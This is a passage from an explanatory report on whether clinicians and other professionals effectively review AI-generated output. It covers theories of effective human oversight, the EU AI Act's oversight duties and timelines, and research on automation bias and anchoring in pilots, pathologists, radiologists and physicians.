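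According to Laux, studies show that people trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop, and trust is a good predictor of use. If the human is not effective, he said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, "that trust is misplaced". Users' own power to intervene may have a similar effect. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* cites research in which people who could adjust an AI's recommendations trusted the system more and complied with it more. An edit button might therefore make a doctor less wary of an AI-written draft.

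None of this shows that a hospital will buy a worse AI scribe, or test it less, because it expects doctors to check the output. To find out, researchers would have to compare the purchases and other safeguards of similar organisations that did and did not rely on user review. Green's cases show courts and agencies using human review to defend their tools, but not what they would have done without that defence. His argument is strongest where a regulator or buyer would have rejected the tool without a promise of human review. Where an organisation would have used the same tool with the same safeguards anyway, even a weak reviewer is worth having, provided they correct more errors than they introduce.

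## The case for oversight as a duty shared with vendors and employers

Supporters of a third position accept that professionals have knowledge the model lacks, and that many review its output badly. They blame much of the bad review on working conditions. They think users can catch errors if vendors build software whose output can be checked and employers give users the time, training and authority to check it.

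Green would require institutions to show by experiment that review works before they adopt a tool. The European Union's AI Act, the main law that follows the third position, instead specifies the conditions that vendors and employers must provide.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out the conditions on which several later papers build. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person can do it effectively if and only if they have all four of the following:

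1. **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does a right to object that everyone ignores.
2. **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to tell which action would reduce it.
3. **Self-control.** The person can choose an action and carry it out, which requires them to be alert and free to act.
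4. **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests their proper weight.

Each condition is a matter of degree. On this account, the first three also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. That is in tension with the American medical boards' policy that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI. If a doctor had no way of knowing that a note was wrong, Sterz and colleagues' account implies that the doctor isn't morally to blame for missing the error. They warn against treating their definition as a legal one, so the doctor might still be liable.

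People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern how overseers feel and don't establish that they catch fewer errors.

### Forty drafts in ten minutes

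Suppose a clinician has ten spare minutes to sign 40 AI-drafted notes, or 15 seconds a note. They could read 13 of the notes at the speed given earlier, about 45 seconds each, or correct two at 4.5 minutes per edit. The clinician can't fully supply any of the four conditions alone.

Clinicians come closest to meeting the condition of causal power, because they can edit a draft or refuse to sign it. Sterz and colleagues distinguish fake options from real but unattractive ones, such as a stop button that halts a whole production line. Discarding a draft and writing the note from scratch is a real option, but clinicians don't have time to do it more than once or twice. They also can't fix the source of repeated errors, because they can't change the model or its instructions.

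The clinician's epistemic access depends partly on others. They remember the visits, but they need the vendor to provide the transcript and a record of which parts of the chart the software used. The hospital is better placed to know which mistakes other clinicians have reported. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select which outputs a person should review. If it marked the five riskiest of the 40 drafts, the clinician could spend two minutes on each, but they would not read the other 35 and would miss any errors in them.

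Self-control depends on the job as well as the person. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job in which so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. When a system usually works, turning to other tasks is rational, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A clinician can try to concentrate after 200 good drafts in a row, but the employer decides how many patients they see and whether they review notes at the end of a long shift.

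Most clinicians presumably want accurate notes, but they also want to see the next patient, and checking the scribe's notes takes some of the time it is meant to save. A hospital that counts patients seen per hour, but not errors corrected, makes this conflict worse. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a human resources manager who has to pick the best candidates and also check the software for unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from reviewing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

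Accountability may make people pay more attention, because they expect to explain their decisions. But it can also weaken oversight if the software requires a written reason for every rejected draft, because a tired clinician may accept a doubtful draft to avoid writing one.

### What employers would have to change

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. One is that people with formal authority to overrule a system can do so in practice.

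From 2014 to 2019, for example, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. The EDPS attributes this failure of fitting intentions to management. It also cites an experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that wasn't. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

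The EDPS recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, show them real failures during training, and make sure nobody suffers for overruling the software. It also recommends that they investigate the whole process after an error before blaming the person who missed it. It suggests a second reviewer for critical decisions and regular outside audits of how far staff depend on the software. How often staff agree with the software is hard to interpret on its own. For example, Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean the tool was good or that officers had stopped questioning it.

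Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the software as if it acted alone and design its safeguards accordingly. A hospital whose doctors sign almost every draft unchanged would then ask whether it would let the AI scribe write straight into the record. If not, it would need stronger evidence that its doctors' signatures add protection.

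### Oversight above the individual user

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that one person checking each output is only part of oversight. They distinguish three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report before it affects a patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many outputs. A clinical safety officer might notice that the tool has become less accurate and ask for retraining.
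- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts, for instance when a hospital's compliance officer requires the retraining.

The layers of oversight need to exchange information. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the radiologist overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern. A governance committee then limits the tool to certain patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and informs the vendor.

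AI scribes would benefit from the same arrangement. Suppose ten doctors each correct a prescription after the scribe drops the words "as needed". Each doctor sees one mistake, but someone who could see all ten corrections would recognise a fault in the scribe and ask the vendor to fix it. The fix would also protect patients whose doctors had missed the error. In the formula for escaped errors, each doctor's checking raises the catch rate, while systemic oversight lowers the error rate.

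Gaube and colleagues also turned their framework into a template for organisations to fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case showed that two people had formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. These trials tested whether the template was usable, so they aren't evidence that fewer errors get through.

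### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act puts some of these ideas into law for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's "provider" is usually the vendor, and its "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its accuracy, and the measures for human oversight.

Under Article 14, providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues match most of this list to their first three conditions. They also find a gap that matters for embedded features. The list covers the system's output but not its input, such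 as the parts of the chart a draft is based on.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention time. A regulator could argue that ten minutes for 40 drafts isn't adequate support, but a hospital could dispute that. The Act has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, although Sterz and colleagues expect its large fines to encourage compliance.

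A deployer may also take on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For example, a hospital could take on these duties if it adapted a note-drafting feature to rank emergency patients by urgency.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

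None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

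Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model by then can keep selling identical units. Vendors of embedded features often replace the underlying language model, so the exemption will often depend on whether regulators count that as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

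The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines only help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. The Commission said guidelines on the requirements themselves would follow, and the July amendments oblige it to cover Articles 13, 14 and 26.

Standards are further along. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards on subjects that include human oversight. Companies that follow such standards can be presumed to comply with the law. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that standards would be available by the end of 2026.

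A draft standard on human oversight came out in August 2026. Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the European text, has clauses on how quickly a person must react, what happens when reviewers are overloaded, testing for automation bias, and limits on how much risk providers may leave for deployers to manage. DIN listed a public comment period that ended on 7 October. Even with a final standard, courts could still decide that a particular design fails to allow effective oversight.

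### Features outside the high-risk class

Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, so many embedded features may never fall under them. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the laws in Annex I, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and the courts. A coding agent in a programmer's editor or a research tool in a private law firm usually meets neither test. A scribe that only drafts notes may not meet them either if it doesn't count as a medical device.

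The July amendments made it harder for features that assist users to count as safety components. The European Parliament and Council explained that a system has no safety function if it serves only for "user assistance", efficiency, automation or convenience. A drafting feature inside a regulated product could still count as one if its failure would endanger people's health. Even systems with a use listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that assessment itself but must document it and register the system.

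Under the draft guidelines, the high-risk rules would cover some products that vendors might prefer to exclude. If a vendor markets a general assistant as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough to exclude the product if its marketing encouraged them.

The law firm Arthur Cox points out that under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The American exclusion for decision support software, by contrast, depends partly on the user's ability to review it.

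Article 4 of the EU AI Act also covers ordinary drafting features, because it applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not "guarantee any specific level" for anyone. A hospital could probably comply by giving its doctors a short course, whether or not they then caught more errors. It could still seek transcripts, error reports and audit data from the vendor, but it would have to negotiate for them in its contract.

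### Objections

Organisations can meet conditions on paper. A vendor can describe the scribe's weaknesses in a manual that nobody reads, and a hospital can record that every doctor has completed a course on automation bias. A checklist would likewise have recorded the Polish advisers' formal authority. Article 14 leaves room for this because it requires that reviewers be enabled to "remain aware" of the bias. Awareness is easy to document, but Green found that telling people to verify the output doesn't remove the bias. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can become symbolic and that compliance is difficult to test.

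Small organisations may not be able to supply the conditions at all. A practice with two doctors has no clinical safety officer or governance committee. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to fill several roles, but a doctor who audits their own corrections is unlikely to find the errors they missed. The vendor could do more of this work, because it may be able to compare corrections from many customers. The vendor would need access to sensitive records, and customers would have to trust it to report faults in its own product.

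Shared duties can also weaken individual ones, because each party may assume that another has checked, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring case. Giving each party a specific task reduces this risk. If the vendor must show the transcript, the hospital must schedule time for the doctor to read the note, and the doctor must read it, an investigator can find out who failed.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody specifies how many errors reviewers should catch. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much effectiveness is enough, and they keep their definition vague so that it can fit different settings. Article 14 requires effective oversight without giving a number. The EDPS calls for standard ways to measure oversight, which would help. But a minimum catch rate alone would be a poor target, because a better model can let fewer errors through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of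 them. A limit on serious errors that escape review would be closer to what patients and clients care about, and would let vendors and employers choose between improving the model and improving the review.

### Where the three positions disagree about the facts

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about who should be responsible for checking AI output. But the three positions also lead to different predictions about what happens when professionals review that output.

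| Question | The user is the right check | User oversight is mostly nominal | Oversight works under the right conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many serious errors do users catch in ordinary work? | Most | Few | It depends heavily on the workplace |
| Why do they miss the others? | They read carelessly or lack training | Human attention fails at this kind of task | They lack time, information or authority |
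| Do vendors show users enough to check the output? | Usually | More information often doesn't help | Only if someone makes them |
| Does liability make users check better? | Yes | It mainly settles who takes the blame | Only if users have the means to check |
| Do training and software design raise the catch rate? | Training does | Not by enough, or not for long | Yes, if employers also allow time |
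| Does the promise of review make organisations less careful? | Not much | Yes | Yes, unless they have duties of their own |

The third position depends more than the others on why reviewers miss errors. If reviewers still miss most serious errors when they have the transcript, enough time and good training, better conditions won't make user oversight effective. If they already catch most of them on an ordinary working day, the extra duties would cost vendors and employers a lot for little gain in safety.

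## Why skilled reviewers miss AI errors

Giving reviewers more time, information and authority will improve review only if they miss errors because they lack these things. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits and control rooms found other causes of missed errors decades before people began reviewing AI-written notes.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s. Airlines had automated much of flying to reduce human error, and the pair suspected that automation was also creating new kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues looked for these errors among pilots of computerised aircraft.

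*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people doing the same job with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

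Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They made the errors despite underestimating its reliability and having accurate gauges on the same screen, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain these results.

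Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because the aid helped on the 88 events when it was right. At the rates in this experiment, the aid would have done net harm if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events, assuming that students didn't become more careful as failures became more common.

Experts make both kinds of error too, according to a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026).

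### Watching for something that rarely happens

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a reliable machine is hard. It mainly concerns industrial plants where computers ran the process and a person watched for faults. Studies of vigilance had found that when very little happens, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that it was "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults, so an alarm would have to do it. But somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators don't monitor a system closely after it has worked well for a long time.

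Some industrial plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings. Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a doctor can click "reviewed" under a note without noticing what it says.

Reading a drafted note is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. But serious errors in notes may be as rare as abnormal readings on a dial. Bainbridge's argument suggests that a doctor will catch a smaller share of these errors as they become rarer, but it doesn't include an estimate of the decline.

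Bainbridge also noticed that people who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. Operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. Someone who has only been monitoring the process has a much less complete picture to act on. Writing a note from scratch probably gives a doctor a similar picture of the visit, because it requires going back over what happened and deciding what mattered. A doctor who reads a finished draft can skip that work.

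Bainbridge argued that when a computer is given a job because it does it better than people, the person checking it has "an impossible task", since they have no better standard for judging its decisions. The problem is smaller for a doctor who was present at the visit.

Parasuraman and Manzey described what looks like complacency more sympathetically, as a shift of attention. When several tasks compete, people attend less to the one the machine handles and more to the others, which is sensible as long as the machine works. Their account suggests that a doctor will review a draft less well when the waiting room is full, and employers can do something about that workload.

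Competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias. Skitka's students followed the moving target no better with the aid than without it, so any attention they shifted away from the gauges didn't visibly improve their tracking. People with only one task have also shown automation bias, perhaps partly because the machine's output is hard to check.

### Anchoring on the machine's answer

An attentive reviewer can still give the AI's answer too much weight. People tend to stay close to the first figure or suggestion they see, a bias psychologists call anchoring, even when they have reason to move away from it.

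*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested for anchoring and automation bias in 28 people who examine tissue for a living. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

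Participants judged 20 images without AI, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The estimates came from a working cell-detection model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But participants also moved a long way towards the AI's answer. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. An expert who estimated 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore end up at about 30%. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

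Moving towards the AI's estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, since it is generally reasonable to give an independent, well-intentioned adviser's estimate about half the weight. The pathologists could also partly tell good advice from bad, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. The 0.30 is worrying because it means they still moved towards estimates that were worse than their own.

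### Why the pathology study counts only reversals

Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate of the tumour cell share fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted automation bias only when an expert was correct working alone but switched to the wrong side after the AI gave a wrong estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or 7%. In another 29, correct AI advice led an expert to fix a wrong first judgement.

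The strict definition is meant to separate errors the AI caused from errors that would have happened anyway. If a pathologist misjudges an image alone and then agrees with the AI's wrong answer, the image may simply have been hard. If the pathologist was right the first time, the AI is a much more likely cause of the error. A review of earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11% using the same kind of measure.

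The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and there was nothing to catch, so it doesn't mean that reviewers catch the other 93% of AI errors. It also excludes errors that both the expert and the AI made, although these harm patients too. Experts often disagree about this task, and nobody judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

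The countdown did not make reversals more common; there were 19 with it and 19 without. In those cases, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases in each group is too few to conclude much from. The researchers also acknowledge that a ten-second timer does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long list of specimens.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI, but participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when the AI was present. A hospital therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence as evidence of a careful review.

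A drafted letter can probably anchor a doctor's judgement in more ways than a percentage can. It suggests which problems to discuss, in what order and with what explanation, and the doctor usually has no earlier version of their own to compare it with. Cognitive forcing is meant to provide that comparison by making users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's.

### Fluent errors and missing questions

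Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She worried that control systems could compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody would notice it until it was out of control. Language models present a similar problem because their errors read like correct sentences. "The patient reports chest pain" looks normal even in a note about a patient who denied having any.

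*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) argues that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims, and that the probability a model assigns to its next words is not the probability that its accounting conclusion is correct. An accountant therefore has to compare the claims with the invoices or contracts behind them.

Fluency may also make reviewers overestimate their understanding. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Green found explanations unreliable as a remedy, but another study cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

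Missing content is even harder to notice. A doctor can catch a wrong dose by comparing it with the prescription, but has to think of a missing question to notice that it was left out.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind at Dartmouth. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies to patients with replies written by clinicians, and sorted the contents of both by theme.

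| Share of replies that contain | Clinicians | AI models without special instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A medical plan | 19% | 82% |

The models mostly answered in cases where clinicians often wanted more information first. The figures for clinicians may be higher than in everyday practice, because many of the replies came from paid experts who had a list of themes to guide them and no other patients waiting.

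Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote in about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A hurried reader could easily have approved the draft, because it was polite and relevant to her medication, and it contained nothing absurd.

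*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues from earlier research that clinicians are unlikely to notice a finding on their own when an AI leaves it out. This is a prediction, but Skitka's experiment with students supports it. Her students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, and 3% of the same events when they had no aid. They only had to look at a gauge or a map, whereas a doctor reading about reflux has to think of pregnancy.

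Better instructions to the model can partly fix the omission before anyone sees the draft. When Seegmiller and colleagues described the themes in the models' instructions, the share of drafts with symptom questions rose from 2% to 26%.

### When skipping the check is rational

The reviewers discussed so far missed errors they were trying to catch, or at least had reason to catch. Sometimes, though, reviewers are better off not looking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a trade-off and argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful.

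*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to verify only if doing so reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. For someone reviewing AI output, that means checking pays when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss to the reviewer > cost of checking

As an illustration, suppose that a check takes 2 minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one. Suppose also that an error that gets through does harm equivalent to 60 lost minutes for the reviewer, in complaints, corrections and embarrassment, and 600 for the patient.

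| Expected gain from a 2-minute check | 5% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the reviewer's loss (60 minutes) | 2.4 minutes | 0.48 minutes |
| Counting the harm to the patient (600 minutes) | 24 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

When the error rate is 5%, checking is just worth the reviewer's time. At 1%, it no longer is, so a reviewer who considers only their own workload will stop. But every 2 minutes of checking still prevents harm equivalent to 4.8 minutes, so the reviewer should continue for the patient's sake.

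For the reviewer, checking breaks even at an error rate of about 4.2%. Counting the patient's harm lowers that to about 0.42%. Between those rates, skipping the check saves the doctor time but puts the patient at risk. A model can enter this range by becoming more accurate. Many doctors will keep checking anyway because they care about their patients, and so count some of the 600 minutes as their own loss. It is harder to keep doing this if they never find out about the errors they missed.

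The result also depends on how well the doctor checks. If rare errors make the doctor less watchful and the chance of catching one falls to 20%, the gain at a 1% error rate is 1.2 minutes, even when harm to the patient is counted in full. That is less than the 2 minutes the check takes, which would be better spent elsewhere, such as on a closer look at a few risky drafts.

Rational skipping and automation bias can look the same to an observer, but they call for different remedies. A reviewer who has weighed the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake should check more often if checking gets easier or the consequences get worse. The *Tutorial* defines automation bias as skipping the check even when it would be worth doing. Skitka's students seem to fit that definition, since they thought the aid failed fairly often and could check it at a glance. But they were taking part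 for course credit and had little to lose from a mistake, so their behaviour may have been partly rational too.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites experiments in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when they could see the consequences of an error more clearly. In the example above, software that cut the time for a check from two minutes to one would halve the reviewer's break-even error rate, to about 2.1%.

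Making the check compulsory is less promising on its own, because an employer can much more easily require reviewers to click a button than to spend two minutes thinking. The *Tutorial* recommends mandatory verification for high-impact actions, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that such checks can become a formality, or make people more attached to a view that was wrong from the start.

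### The cost of correcting a draft

The inequality leaves out the time it takes to fix an error. If a correction takes 10 minutes, catching an error saves the reviewer 50 minutes instead of 60. At a 5% error rate, the expected gain falls from 2.4 minutes to 2.0, which barely covers the time spent checking. A busy reviewer therefore has less reason to look for problems in a draft that is harder to correct.

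The Dartmouth researchers tried to estimate how much correction AI drafts need. A Dartmouth news story reported that correcting a draft can take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch, and that the team had analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but both statements need some qualification.

Seegmiller and colleagues used about 144,000 of those conversations to train models and three sets of messages, 700 in total, for testing. They trained a language model to check whether the content of each sentence in a clinician's reply appeared in the AI draft. Content missing from the draft counted as something the clinician would have to add, and leftover content as something to delete. The researchers combined the two into a single score, which they interpret as the expected reduction in editing compared with writing from scratch. The model's judgments matched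 those of human experts 96% of the time. The researchers didn't time anyone, and the hospital was not using AI drafts for live messages.

The best models reduced expected editing by 25% to 26%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions that described the themes, did best. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20% of their content matched the clinician's reply, so most of the editing would be deletion. The test used only 100 messages, which were partly synthetic because the researchers didn't want to send real patients' messages to a commercial model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

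Whether a 26% reduction saves any time depends on how long it takes to read the draft and decide what to keep. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that a draft substantially helps only if physicians edit less than 30% of it. He also says doctors he works with save about a quarter of their time on short messages. The Dutch hospital's clinicians, who did use drafts with real patients, took almost exactly as long with drafts as without. So drafts may take more time than they save for some messages, especially long ones, but the Dartmouth study doesn't show that they do overall. The Dartmouth team plans to measure editing time next.

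When the researchers used one clinician's reply, rather than an AI's, as a draft for another clinician, it reduced expected editing by only 24%. Good clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, so a better model might not score much higher unless it learned an individual clinician's preferences.

The score also counts many differences of taste as edits. In practice, a clinician would probably leave most of a sensible reply alone, whether a colleague or an AI drafted it. This saves time and usually does no harm. But the clinician then has to tell which differences matter, such as the missing question about pregnancy. Approving the draft takes a click, while adding that question means deleting a plausible paragraph and writing a new one.

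## What clinicians catch and miss

In published research, clinicians caught anywhere from about 16% to 82% of AI errors. Most of these figures come from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. The best recent evidence from a working department is one small trial, in which doctors caught most errors of one kind and few of another.

### Wrong advice about a mammogram

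In the much-cited *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

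| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly a catch rate, because anyone who gave the correct category had rejected the wrong one. The most experienced group's rate was more than double the least experienced group's, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

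Inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill with the scale at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Deferring to the AI is reasonable for someone who believes that. These radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it overstated the danger in an image, which in practice might lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

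Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 may have been hard to classify anyway, so the table doesn't show how many mistakes the wrong suggestions caused.

A July 2026 study in *Radiology* included that comparison and used a commercial product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten people read mammograms alone, and again six weeks later with an AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis. The median reader found 71% of these missed cancers alone but only 39% with the tool, a drop of nearly half.

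The tool's false alarms did no such damage. On 14 healthy mammograms where the tool had marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, but only two did after seeing its marks. The marks carried low suspicion scores, which may have reassured the readers.

Readers can look at a mark and dismiss it, but when the tool misses a cancer, they have no mark to check. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked around slightly less when the tool had missed a cancer, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. That change is small next to a drop of 32 percentage points, so readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and decided they were harmless.

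Neither experiment shows that AI makes breast screening worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% less reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

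The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham test set, so the set was very different from ordinary screening. If a tool misses few cancers and finds many that people overlook, it can help patients even though readers seldom catch its mistakes. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

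### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

AI for reading mammograms gives the reader a category or a mark, while a language model gives the doctor an argument, which may be persuasive even when it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. *NEJM AI* published the results in April 2026. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and gave the other half recommendations without errors.

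Three graders scored the answers without knowing which physicians had received flawed advice. Physicians who received it averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

The averages for the first group include three cases in which the advice was sound. If those physicians did as well on the sound cases as the other group did overall, they must have diagnosed about 62% of the flawed cases correctly to average 76.1%. That is better than even the most experienced radiologists managed in 2023. But some of these physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

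All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't establish whether this training affected automation bias, although Ashoo reports that it made no difference. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. It does show that errors in the advice led to worse diagnoses, even among doctors who had learned to look for them.

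Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a trial with 111 medical students that included a group given no AI explanations. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate than having none, while correct explanations didn't significantly improve them. The students were novices, who have little knowledge of their own to check a plausible explanation against.

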